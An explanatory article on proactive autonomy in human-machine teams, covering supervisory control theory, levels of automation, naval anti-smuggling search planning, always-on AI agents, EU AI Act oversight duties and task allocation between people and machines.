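# Proactive autonomy in human-machine teams: how machines can act ahead while people stay in charge

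## What acting ahead under human supervision means

In a hybrid team, people work with autonomous machines or software agents towards shared goals. Proactive autonomy is the machines' ability to predict what the team will need and to start on it, or hand it to another member, before anyone asks. One person, the supervisor, remains accountable for the goals, and directs and corrects the machines instead of doing each task. The idea grew out of military planning and human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment. By 2026 companies were also selling AI agents that work this way.

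For example, a naval staff might keep four patrol aircraft over a stretch of ocean to look for smugglers' boats. A planning program reads the weather forecast, calculates that a storm will close the northern sector by evening, and predicts that the boats will go south. An ordinary program would do nothing until the commander asked for a new plan. A proactive one sends an aircraft south at two in the afternoon and tells the commander. If the prediction is right, the aircraft is in place when the boats arrive. If it is wrong, or if the commander has information the program lacks, such as a tip about a boat in the north, the aircraft is in the wrong place, and the commander has to find out early enough to bring it back.

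*Context-Driven Proactive Decision Support for Hybrid Teams*, by Manisha Mishra, Krishna Pattipati and colleagues (AI Magazine, fall 2019), describes the general problem of getting machines to take on tasks by themselves while still working closely with people, and "without displacing humans from their supervisory role". That role is to make sure that the team can still reach its goals. The group came to this problem from military command. Its earlier paper, *A Context-Driven Framework for Proactive Decision Support With Applications* (Mishra, Sidoti and colleagues, 2017), dealt with staffs who must plan and replan missions quickly while conditions shift unpredictably. The idea of machines as team members was already established by 2019. In the same issue of the magazine, Philip Cohen, Barbara Grosz and four co-authors noted that they and many others had argued for it for three decades.

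The 2019 article has four research questions. In plain words:

1. How can a planner write down which people, machines, tasks and resources depend on one another?
2. How can the team tell quickly which of the changing facts around a mission matter enough to alter the plan?
3. Which machine or software agent should get which task, if the team is to perform well?
4. How can machines offer good plans unprompted while allowing for the mental state of the person who has to deal with them, who may be overloaded or tired?

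The second question is about context, meaning the changing facts that decide which action is right. Mishra, Pattipati and colleagues treat context as a space with many dimensions, which might include fuel, visibility and the operator's workload. The situation at any moment is a point in that space, and it moves as the facts change. A plan suits some region of the space, so acting ahead means predicting when the point will leave that region and changing the plan before it does. Naval planning algorithms supply these predictions.

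Only the fourth question concerns the person, and none of the four covers how that person stops or reverses something a machine has begun. Any answer has to be consistent with the person's supervisory role, but the description of that role comes from an older literature.

### The supervisor's five functions

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the theory of supervisory control from the 1960s onwards, partly for robots that people operate from a distance. Because signals to such a robot arrive late, an operator who steers it by hand sees the effect of each movement only after a delay and tends to overcorrect. In 1967, Sheridan and William Ferrell proposed putting a computer at the robot's end to run the fast cycle of sensing and moving, while the person sends occasional instructions and receives continual reports. The delay still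 slows the operator in giving the robot tasks, but it no longer makes the steering unstable. Engineers also don't have to automate everything, since they can leave unsolved problems to the person.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI agents. The supervisor first plans, which for the naval commander means deciding what the patrol is for and how to run it. The supervisor then teaches the computer that plan by entering sectors, priorities and fuel reserves or, with a present-day AI agent, by configuring and prompting it. While the machine works, the supervisor monitors it for faults and departures from the plan, and intervenes if necessary. Afterwards, the supervisor learns from what happened and adjusts the next round.

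Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long. Supervisors' attention drifts, and odd readings start to look normal to them. Baum and colleagues add that the more of a process a machine takes over, the less of it a person can watch without losing the labour savings the machine was meant to bring. They conclude that good supervision then depends more on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards. Long spells of monitoring also cause the out-of-the-loop problem, in which supervisors lose the awareness and skill they need to take over.

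A machine that acts ahead is harder to monitor. In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor has already planned the task and taught it to the machine, so the supervisor knows what to look for. For example, a commander who has ordered a search expects its results. If the commander's aircraft instead turns south because of a program's prediction, the commander must first find out that it has changed course.

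### Levels and stages of automation

In a 1978 report on undersea robots, Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much say the person keeps. At level 1 the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. From level 7 up the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterward at level 7, tells them only if asked at level 8, and decides whether to tell them at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

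Levels 5 and 6 matter most for acting ahead. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The usual wording of the levels comes from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, although the list often appears under the title of the 1978 report, as in Simpson's slides *Command and Control Theory* (2021).

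Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person says nothing. At level 5, management by consent, the aircraft stays where it is until the commander answers. At level 6, management by exception, the aircraft leaves unless the commander objects within the veto window, the time between the announcement and the action. The 1978 version of level 6 had the computer tell the person in plenty of time to stop the action. A five-second veto window would hardly meet that standard, though it would satisfy the 2000 wording.

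Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also noticed that a single number hides what the machine is doing. They divided automation into four stages, each of which can have its own level:

- information acquisition, such as collecting radar returns and weather reports;
- information analysis, such as forecasting when the storm will close the northern sector;
- decision selection, such as choosing which aircraft to move;
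- action implementation, such as sending the new route and flying it.

A designer could therefore automate the first two stages almost completely and still keep the choice of aircraft at level 5. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging such a design first by its effect on the person, including workload, complacency, loss of skill and situation awareness (the grasp of what is happening and what comes next), and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. They were wary of highly automated decisions where an error could do serious harm. Later researchers have criticised the ten levels as a guide to design, but anyone who builds a proactive system still has to choose whether it needs a person's approval before it acts or acts unless a person objects.

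### Proactivity and autonomy

Proactivity concerns who starts a task, while autonomy concerns how much of it the machine then does without help. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the other. Neither the levels nor the stages specify who starts a task, so a system at level 6 may be working on an order that the commander gave a minute ago, or on a need that nobody has mentioned.

| | The machine does little without help | The machine does much without help |
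|---|---|---|
| A person starts the task | The commander asks for three search routes and picks one. | The commander orders a search, and the aircraft plan and fly all of it. |
| The machine starts the task | The planner predicts the storm and proposes a move. No aircraft turns until the commander approves. | The planner predicts the storm, sends an aircraft south and reports that it has done so. |

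Some commercial software starts things but can do almost nothing alone, which is one of the less obvious combinations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a feature the company added to Codex, its coding tool, in October guesses the user's next message and places it in the message box. Pressing a key accepts the guess but does not send it.

By contrast, a feature from the previous month lets an event in a connected app, such as a new message in a channel, set off an automation. The user describes beforehand what to watch for and what to do about it. Although nobody has to start the automation when the event occurs, this is not acting ahead in the sense meant here, because a preset rule requires the action, as with a thermostat.

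Broad goals make it harder to tell acting ahead from following an order. If the commander's standing order is to keep the whole area covered, the program that sends an aircraft south is serving that order. But the order didn't require that aircraft to move at that hour. The program moved it because of a prediction, which can be wrong without the commander knowing.

### What it takes for the goals to remain achievable

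The supervisor's role in the 2019 article, ensuring that the goals are achievable, can look undemanding. Spelled out, it means that at every point while the machines act, a person can still notice a problem, decide what to do about it and carry out the correction before it is too late. "Too late" has a definite position in time, the last recoverable point: the latest moment at which a correction can still save the goal. The condition is then

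time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ time left until the last recoverable point.

Suppose the program sends the aircraft south at 14:00. The commander has a tip that a boat will cross the northern sector at 16:00, and the aircraft needs 50 minutes to fly back, so the last recoverable point is 15:10. If the commander sees the notice at 14:30, spends 15 minutes checking it against the tip and takes five more to get an order to the crew, the aircraft turns round at 14:50 and arrives with 20 minutes to spare. If another incident keeps the commander away from the screen until 15:00, the same steps end at 15:20 and the aircraft arrives ten minutes after the boat, even though the commander had full authority to recall it the whole time.

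Waiting for approval also carries risk. If the boats really had been going south, a program that held the aircraft back until a busy commander answered could also have missed them. Waiting has a last recoverable point too, and how much time there is before reaching such a point depends on the action. A commander can recall an aircraft but cannot recover the fuel it has burned.

### Always-on agents

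For decades, the people who supervised proactive machines were mostly trained operators, such as naval staffs and air traffic controllers. Now subscribers do it too, between other tasks. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents called dots. *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". A user gives a dot a goal, connects it to the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The dot has its own computer in the cloud, keeps working between conversations and brings back results for review. From late October, dots could also text some American users unprompted with updates that might be relevant to them.

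The first release was for the more expensive plans and excluded individual subscribers in much of Europe. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and switching them on by default for large organisations. OpenAI also promises there that dots "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

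In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the dot in that example gathers and analyses information on its own initiative, and the action is at level 5. In another example, a dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. OpenAI mentions no approval there, which is reasonable as long as looking commits the user to nothing. The rule for spending money is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, before a dot pays through ChatGPT's payment feature, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set their own rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. A list of controls cannot show how often users notice a dot's mistakes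 in time.

Baum and colleagues explain why that may be hard. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she is still making each decision herself and gains little from the agent. If she only reviews overall patterns occasionally, her review is too coarse to protect what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. Actions that each matter little may add up to serious harm, and the pattern may become visible only after the harm is done. In this example, monitoring is again the function that fails first. The argument is philosophical and the case is hypothetical, so the paper doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

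### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union has put part of the supervisor's role into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

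- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

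For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Most of the five abilities in Article 14 fall under Sheridan's monitoring and intervening, the two functions that Baum and colleagues expect to weaken as agents do more. They say that rules a person sets before the agent starts "arguably" count as oversight under Article 14 too. None of the five abilities includes a time limit, so a stop button meets the wording of the last one even if the overseer can't reach it before the last recoverable point. A court or regulator might still read a time requirement into the word "effectively".

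The 2024 Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is now part of the Act, and Article 113 gives the binding dates. Even once the duties apply, Article 14 will cover only some systems. The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it does not cover the naval planner. A dot that watches an internet bill is very unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that an employer uses to rank job applicants probably would.

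## How a machine anticipates what will be needed

Before a planning program sends a patrol aircraft south unasked, it collects facts about the weather, the boats and the aircraft, fits them into a model of the situation, and uses the model to calculate what the team will need in a few hours. It also keeps checking whether the plan still fits new facts. AI agents that offer unrequested help go through much the same steps, using information from conversations and screens instead of radar and weather reports.

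### From readings to a prediction

A designer starts by choosing what the machine will sense. Pfautz, Ganberg and colleagues (2015), in *A General Context-Aware Framework for Improved Human-System Interactions*, list sources they have used: phone sensors, cameras that track posture, monitors of heart rate and skin temperature, and software that logs what people click. Recording everything mostly adds noise, so they rank the possible facts by how easily a machine can observe them and how much they affect decisions. They also look for questions about work that experts answer with "it depends", because whatever the answer depends on probably belongs in the model.

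Their own model, the context engine, is a graph, or network of linked items. Each aircraft, person, task and goal is an item with attributes, such as fuel, and links to other items, such as the task an aircraft is flying. The engine keeps old values as well as current ones, so a program can use falling fuel readings to work out when an aircraft will have to land. Viklund, Oonk and Jaramillo (2017) argue in *The Role of Transactive Memory (TM) in Proactive Decision Support (PDS)* that a team's model should also record who knows what. A program could then send a question about an informant to the officer who handles informants. Neither group tested its proposal.

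To get from a graph of the present to a forecast, Mishra and colleagues proposed dynamic hierarchical Bayesian networks in 2017. In a Bayesian network, the probability of one thing depends on others. For example, the chance that the boats go south depends on whether the storm closes the northern sector, which depends on the wind. A dynamic network repeats this structure for successive times, so the present state gives probabilities for later ones. A hierarchical network arranges the variables in layers.

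New observations then shift the probabilities. Suppose the planner estimates a 30% chance that the smugglers are using a southern route, and radar picks up a fast boat heading south. If this sighting is three times as likely when they are using that route as when they aren't, the odds go from 3:7 to 9:7, and the probability rises to 56%. The team now probably needs an aircraft in the south, though nobody has asked for one.

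Programs can infer people's goals from their actions. Pfautz and colleagues have used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds goals that would explain what people did, and hidden Markov models, which estimate what task someone is doing from a sequence of observed steps.

A machine learns of some changes in context directly, as when an aircraft reports a fault. In the context engine, such a report updates the graph, starts any algorithm that depends on it and alerts the other programs that have subscribed. Other changes can be detected only when people's observations differ from the model's predictions. Hansen, Jacobs and colleagues (2011), in *Information Domination*, hoped to use such differences to detect changes in how pirates off the Horn of Africa operated.

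### A map of where the boats will be

Hansen's team, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, built the kind of map the Connecticut planners depend on. The team's records of attacks from January 2007 to July 2010 showed that waves strongly affected pirates, who use small boats, and that wind affected them less. The Navy already issued a daily piracy forecast, but sea conditions made up 90% of its weighting, and it used little intelligence beyond the locations of past attacks.

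The new method simulates a single pirate boat. The boat leaves its base, crosses to a hunting area, looks for merchant ships and goes home. Intelligence supplies the likely bases and tactics, and forecasts supply the winds, waves and currents. The program repeats this tens of thousands of times, each time drawing new values for uncertain factors such as the boat's base and speed. The density of simulated boats in each patch of sea gives the probability that a pirate will be there. When a real sighting comes in, the program adjusts the simulated tracks to account for it.

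An attack also requires a vulnerable ship within sight and a sea calm enough for boarding, so the team multiplied the three probabilities. The result was zero across large areas where the intelligence showed no pirates. Hansen and colleagues thought the intelligence was most likely wrong or incomplete, so they added an "intelligence inadequacy" term that gives those areas a small probability. They acknowledged that this made the method less rigorous in theory.

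Lingyi Zhang, David Sidoti and colleagues describe a similar map for drug smuggling in the *Journal of Advances in Information Fusion* (2020). Each entry combines the probability that a reported smuggling case is real with the probability that, if it is, the boat will be in a given cell of sea at a given hour. In their calculations, however, they assume that every report is true, so a case from a source who is right half the time counts as much as one from a source who is always right.

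### Placing the interception ships

Mishra, Sidoti and colleagues, in *Dynamic Resource Management and Information Integration for Proactive Decision Support and Planning* (2015), explain how the map becomes a plan. They divide the coming days into periods of between one and 24 hours. For piracy, the planner positions the slow interception ships first, choosing a place for every ship in every period so as to make this total as large as possible:

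Σ over k of γ^(k−1) × Σ over g of A(g,k) × [1 − Π over i of (1 − I(i,g,k) × D(i,g,k))]

Here Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together". The other symbols are:

- k, the period, from 1 to the last one planned;
- γ, a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later periods count for less (at 0.9, the third period has 81% of the weight of the first);
- g, a cell of sea;
- A(g,k), the probability of a pirate attack in that cell in that period, taken from the map;
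- i, an interception ship;
- I(i,g,k), the probability that ship i, from its position in that period, can reach an attack in cell g in time;
- D(i,g,k), which is 1 if the cell is within the ship's radar range and 0 if it isn't.

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one ship stops an attack in the cell. If two ships each have a 50% chance, together they have a 75% chance, so the second adds only 25 percentage points and may be more useful elsewhere.

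To find I, the planner calculates how far a ship and its helicopter can travel in the time allowed, typically 30 minutes, including ten to launch the helicopter. A 20-knot ship with a 120-knot helicopter can cover about 43 nautical miles. The formula treats interception as certain if this range is at least half the distance to the cell, which here means any cell within 87 nautical miles. At 130 nautical miles the chance is two in three, although a cell beyond radar range still contributes nothing.

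A ship's speed and the weather limit which cells it can reach in the next period. A position that looks good today may therefore be poor if it leaves the ship too far from tomorrow's danger, so the planner works out several periods at once, though the ships carry out only the first move. When the next map arrives, the planner recalculates the whole plan, starting from the old solution.

Trying every combination takes too long for a large fleet, so the planner improves one ship's route at a time. It tests each possible next move by filling in the rest of the route with a simple rule and keeps the move with the best total.

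### Choosing where the aircraft search

The planner then divides the water that the ships don't cover into rectangular boxes and assigns search aircraft to them. For smuggling it reverses the order and places the aircraft first, because it can reassign them more often than the ships. The chance that an aircraft finds its target is

P = p × (1 − e^(−w × v × t / S))

where p is the probability that the target is in the box, w is the width of the strip that the aircraft's sensors sweep, v is its speed, t is the time it spends searching and S is the area of the box. The constant e is about 2.718. The product w × v × t is the area the aircraft sweeps. The formula comes from Bernard Koopman's work for the US Navy on finding submarines in the Second World War. It assumes a random search, in which the aircraft sometimes covers the same water twice, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

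For example, suppose an aircraft sweeps a strip 20 miles wide at 200 miles an hour for six hours, so it covers 24,000 square miles. The planner is considering two boxes. The smaller box covers 24,000 square miles and has a 50% chance of containing the boat. The larger box, which includes the smaller one, covers 60,000 square miles and has a 90% chance of containing the boat.

- Small box: 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.316
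- Large box: 0.9 × 0.330 = 0.297

The small box is slightly better because the aircraft spreads the same effort too thinly over the large one. When rough seas halve the sweep width, the results fall to 0.197 for the small box and 0.163 for the large one.

Now an informant tells the commander that the boat may stop at a second meeting point, outside the small box but inside the large one. An analyst enters the tip, which lowers the probability that the boat is in the small box from 50% to 40%. Searching the small box now has a 0.4 × 0.632 = 0.253 chance of success, while the large box stays at 0.297. The large box is the better choice whenever the small box's probability is below about 47%. If nobody enters the tip, the program keeps recommending the small box.

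A search that finds nothing can also change where the aircraft should search next. Suppose there was no tip, and the aircraft searched the small box and found nothing. The search had a 63% chance of finding the boat if it was there, so the probability that the boat is in the small box falls from 50% to 27%. The probability for the large box is still 85%. If the boat has stayed in the same area, a second search has a 28% chance of finding it in the large box and a 17% chance in the small one. A planner that had fixed both searches using the morning's map would have sent the aircraft to the small box twice.

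### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues built their planner, the Courses Of Action Simulation Tool (COAST), for Joint Interagency Task Force South, the American organisation that directs the search for drug smugglers in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. COAST typically plans 72 hours ahead. Officers can change its proposals and rerun the simulation with the altered plan. The task force was testing the algorithms in 2020.

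In the main published scenario, ten aircraft looked for ten smuggling boats carrying 12,200 kilograms of cocaine in total. One planning method's plan was expected to find 7,828 kilograms, or 64%. Zhang and colleagues then simulated 100,000 smugglers' journeys, and the six planning methods they compared found between 7,610 and 7,648 kilograms on average. They drew those journeys from the same probability map that the planner had used, so the test shows that the plans suit the map but not that real smugglers go where it predicts.

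Speed matters for a planner that has to start again with every new map. With five aircraft, an exhaustive search took 44 minutes to produce a plan with an expected find of 6,762 kilograms. One of the quick methods took less than half a second, and its plan's expected find was only 1.5% lower.

Outside comparisons were less favourable. Riley (2023), in *Evaluation of Courses of Action Simulation Tool*, built a separate optimisation model at the Naval Postgraduate School. COAST's expected number of detections came, on average, within 22% of that model's optimum with one target and 16% with two. The larger gap may partly reflect the different model and scenarios. Campos (2014), in *An analysis of mathematical models to improve counter-drug smuggling operations*, examined the step from a probability map to a search plan, using another tool meant for the same task force. The method worked very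 well in most cases but badly in some.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how much the map itself helps. Compared with a map that treats every cell as equally likely, a map of smugglers' historical routes increased the expected number of interceptions by 884%, and one based on current intelligence and weather increased it by 1,445%. The historical routes alone therefore accounted for about 60% of the total gain. Both increases are measured against a very weak baseline, since no experienced officer would search the ocean as if every part of it were equally promising.

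The same group tested a ship-routing program on the loss of the cargo ship *El Faro* in Hurricane Joaquin in October 2015. In *Why Context and Context-Driven Decision Support Matters*, Sidoti reports that the program found up to eight safe routes, all of which had the ship wait along the way for the weather to pass. Sidoti ran the program after the ship had sunk, so the result can't show whether the captain would have taken its advice.

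None of these tests compared officers who had the search planner with officers who didn't, so how much it improves a human team's results is still unmeasured. Mishra and colleagues do mention experiments with people, but those were for a separate program that assigns ships and aircraft to tasks in an operations centre.

### How AI agents infer what a person needs

An AI agent in an office has no equation for how its user moves. It has to guess from what the user says, reads and did before. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, describe a system that does this continuously. It takes in what reaches the user's phone, computer or smart glasses, and its components include models that describe images and others that transcribe speech. A language model called IntentFlow reads the resulting text piece by piece and chooses one of three responses each time:

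- stay silent and wait for the next piece;
- help at once, using only the current conversation, for example by explaining a term that has just come up in a meeting;
- search its memory of the user first, and then either help or stay silent after all.

The memory has three layers. A short profile of lasting facts about the user, such as profession and preferences, is always in the model's context. A working memory covers the current session, and a larger, searchable store holds past sessions. After each session, the system revises the profile by lowering its confidence in old preferences, raising it for those that new evidence supports, and discarding evidence that looks like a one-off.

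Xie and colleagues trained IntentFlow on about 100,000 synthetic examples and then on 2,000 sessions drawn from real users and the internet. They tested it on transcripts of real speech from another 100 sessions, divided into 3,936 turns. Annotators had marked 42% of the turns as moments when the user needed something. A second language model judged whether the help offered matched the need. The main score averages two percentages: how often a system helped correctly when there was a need, and how often it was right when there wasn't. This is similar to what Viklund and colleagues propose, which is to score proactive tools on their hits, misses and false alarms.

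| | Right when help was needed | Right when it was not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 83.3 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 66.5 | 88.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 38.9 | 93.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model IntentFlow started from | 28.8 | 88.9 | 58.9 |

IntentFlow scored 25 points higher than its own starting model, which shows how much the special training helped. The commercial models in the comparison had no such training. They were also small, fast models, and newer ones have since appeared, so the table doesn't show how well the best general models of late 2026 would do. The test used only speech, so it didn't measure how well the system reads screens.

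Even at 84%, IntentFlow makes many mistakes. In a typical session, which had 39 turns and lasted about 20 minutes, its error rates work out to roughly three unwanted interruptions and three missed or mishandled needs.

Most systems did worse in long conversations, but in different ways. Over 60 turns, or about half an hour, Gemini-3-Flash's average score fell from 85.6 to 70.8, largely because it spoke up more often when nobody needed it. GPT-5-Mini instead missed more needs. IntentFlow's average fell less, from 86.1 to 81.8.

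In a small test by Xie and colleagues, twenty participants rated the system in each of three settings. Most ratings were around 3 or 4. They were highest for learning and lowest for daily life, where some were close to 1. In a separate five-minute learning task, average quiz scores were about 6 without the system and between 7 and 7.5 with it, but each group had only five people, too few to establish a reliable effect.

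### How predictions fail

Old data is the simplest cause. Mishra and colleagues assume that targets keep moving in the same pattern between map updates, which may be a day apart. A smuggler's speedboat doing 30 knots covers 720 nautical miles in a day, crossing 24 cells of COAST's grid, but crosses only one cell between hourly updates. Behaviour can also change permanently, in which case more frequent weather reports won't help. Hansen and colleagues note that pirates had already shifted their attacks in response to patrols. Successful predictions can therefore make later ones less accurate, because the people they help to catch learn to go elsewhere.

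A prediction can also be right and serve the wrong goal. COAST's users can ask it to maximise the weight of drugs found, the number of boats detected or the number of smugglers detected. With the same aircraft and the same map, Zhang and colleagues got three different plans:

| Goal given to the planner | Expected cocaine (kg) | Expected boats | Expected smugglers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of drugs | 7,828 | 3.41 | 8.21 |
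| Number of boats | 6,619 | 3.85 | 8.67 |
| Number of smugglers | 7,036 | 4.13 | 9.37 |

If headquarters decides that arrests now matter more than seizures and nobody changes the setting, the planner will keep sending aircraft after the heaviest cargoes. It will then find 12% fewer smugglers than it could, even if its forecast is correct. The table also shows a weakness in the quick method used to produce the plans, because the plan meant to detect the most boats detects fewer boats than the plan meant to detect the most smugglers.

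With AI agents, the more likely mistake is a wrong guess about what someone wants. A person reading about flights to Lisbon may be planning a holiday or checking a colleague's expenses. An agent's memory of the user helps it tell which, but can also mislead it. PASK discards one-off evidence, which keeps a stray remark from distorting the user's profile but may also delay the system's response when the user really has changed jobs or given up meat.

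Waiting for more evidence reduces all these errors, but it takes time. Suppose that at 14:00 the naval planner estimates a 60% chance that the boats will reach the southern sector at 16:00. A weather report due at 15:00 will either raise the chance to 85% or rule the move out. The flight takes 50 minutes, so the aircraft can wait for the report and still arrive in time.

However, the report won't include the commander's tip about a boat crossing the north at 16:00. If the aircraft leaves at 14:00, the commander has 70 minutes to recall it, as in the earlier example. If it leaves at 15:00, the machine is acting on a later, more accurate prediction, but the commander has only 30 minutes to recall the aircraft.

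## Dividing tasks between people and machines in advance

When a planning program predicts that smugglers will go south, the team has to plan new search routes, judge whether an informant's tip contradicts the forecast, rearrange the crews' shifts and report to headquarters. Task allocation, which human-factors researchers also call function allocation, means deciding which person or machine does each job, and when. Engineers can set the division when they design the system, or a program can recalculate it as the day goes on.

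### Fitts's list

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each did better. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, generalising from particular cases and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine operations, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. The list suggested giving each task to whichever side does it better.

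The list is out of date, because software now recognises patterns and recalls facts well. Even an updated list would have two faults, which Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012) describe in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*. One is that whether a person or a machine does a task better depends on the situation. A program may plan search routes well while weather data is coming in, but badly once the feed fails. A commander may be the best judge of an informant's tip, except during an emergency. A division of tasks that engineers fixed years earlier does not adjust to these changes.

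The other fault is that automation changes the task instead of simply removing it. Bradshaw and colleagues compare it to having a five-year-old help with the dishes. The adult does less washing but has to watch the child, which may take just as much effort. Similarly, a commander who hands route planning to a program has to check the routes, and any sensible division of tasks has to count the time that takes.

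### Allocation as an optimisation

By 2019, a review by Emilie Roth and colleagues had concluded that allocation is a matter of exploring trade-offs between alternative divisions of work, as Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) recount. An optimisation makes the trade-off explicit. The planner looks for the division with the highest total value that still fits into the supervisor's time:

maximise Σ over i of [x(i) × h(i) + (1 − x(i)) × m(i)]

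subject to Σ over i of [x(i) × t(i) + (1 − x(i)) × c(i)] ≤ T − R

The symbols are:

- i, a task;
- x(i), which is 1 if the person does the task and 0 if the machine does it;
- h(i) and m(i), the value of the result when the person or the machine does it;
- t(i), the minutes the person needs to do the task;
- c(i), the minutes the person needs to check the machine's work;
- T, the minutes the person has;
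- R, the minutes the planner holds back for surprises.

Suppose the commander has 60 minutes, wants to keep 15 in reserve, and has four tasks: planning the search routes (A), judging the tip (B), reporting to headquarters (C) and preparing the crew rota (D). The values are invented scores.

| Task | Commander's minutes | Value | Minutes to check the machine | Value | Extra minutes if the commander does it | Extra value |
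|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 1 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| C | 15 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| D | 30 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 25 | 2 |

The commander does every task better than the machine, so the rule drawn from Fitts's list would give the commander all four. That would take 90 minutes. What matters is how much value each extra minute of the commander's time adds, and on that measure B is far ahead, because the machine is poor at judging tips. These are the plans worth comparing:

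| Tasks the commander does | Minutes needed | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 28 |
| B | 37 | 34 |
| B and C | 49 | 35 |
| A and B | 53 | 35 |
| B and D | 62 | 36 |
| All four | 90 | 38 |

With 45 minutes to allocate, the best plan gives the commander only B, for a value of 34. Without the reserve, the commander could also do A or C, which would raise the value by one point to 35.

Keeping a reserve lowers the total from 35 to 34 but gives some protection against emergencies. Suppose the commander keeps no reserve, spends 40 minutes on B and C, and then has to deal with an engine fault for 15 minutes. The remaining five minutes are enough to check the machine's routes or its rota, but not both. If unchecked work counts for nothing, the commander does best to check the routes, and the total falls from 35 to 27. With the reserve, the same emergency brings the commander's work to 52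 minutes and the total stays at 34. On these assumptions, the reserve is worth having if the chance of such an emergency is more than one in eight.

A designer who left out the checking time would produce a worse plan. They would calculate that the commander could do both A and B in exactly 45 minutes. The plan would actually take 53 minutes because C and D still need checking, and it would use up more than half of the reserve before anything went wrong.

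A program can also rerun the calculation when conditions change, including the supervisor's workload. If the weather feed fails and the value of the machine's routes drops from 9 to 2, the best plan is to give the commander A and leave B to the machine, for a value of 29 in 38 minutes. Keeping the old split would yield 27. Four tasks can be divided in only 16 ways, but each new task doubles the number, and 20 tasks can be divided in more than a million ways. Larger teams therefore need quick approximate methods, as the naval planners did for their search routes.

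The arithmetic is easier than estimating how good the machine's work will be and how long a person will take to check it, both of which vary from day to day. The Automotive Research Center's *Optimal Distribution of Tasks in Human-Autonomy Teams*, a University of Michigan project that began in 2019 with US Army partners, identified some of the limits these estimates must account for. People have limited attention and reaction time and get tired, while machines have limited computing power, sensor data and accuracy. The project planned to begin with simplified models of both, and to put real people into virtual missions only in its third year.

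### The objection that tasks depend on one another

The formula adds up the values as if the tasks were independent, but in the example the search routes should take the tip into account. If the program finishes the routes at 14:05 and the commander decides at 14:25 that the tip is sound, the routes are no longer worth 9. The aircraft go to the wrong place even though the program and the commander each did their own task properly.

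Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, make this objection to the whole tradition of dividing work by the ten levels of automation. They think the scale leaves out interdependence, meaning the ways in which team members rely on each other during a shared activity. Several of their complaints follow from that:

- The scale mixes work on the task, such as selecting an action, with teamwork, such as asking for approval or reporting what happened.
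- The order of the levels is doubtful. Offering options ranks below choosing one, but a program that filters the options before anyone sees them may have more influence than one that chooses openly.
- Autonomy depends on where one draws the edge of the task. A car that can follow an empty road is fully autonomous at that and helpless in traffic.
- The levels describe a sequence of steps, although people and machines usually work at the same time. A person with a chance to veto an action must already be watching.

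Their most practical complaint is that a level of automation does little to help a designer predict what a change will do. Suppose a program lists possible aircraft moves and selects one when the commander asks, and an engineer then lets it select without being asked. On the scale, this is just more automation. In terms of dependence, the commander has lost the chance to steer the selection and can no longer see the options the program rejected. Not seeing those options matters when only the commander would have recognised the best one.

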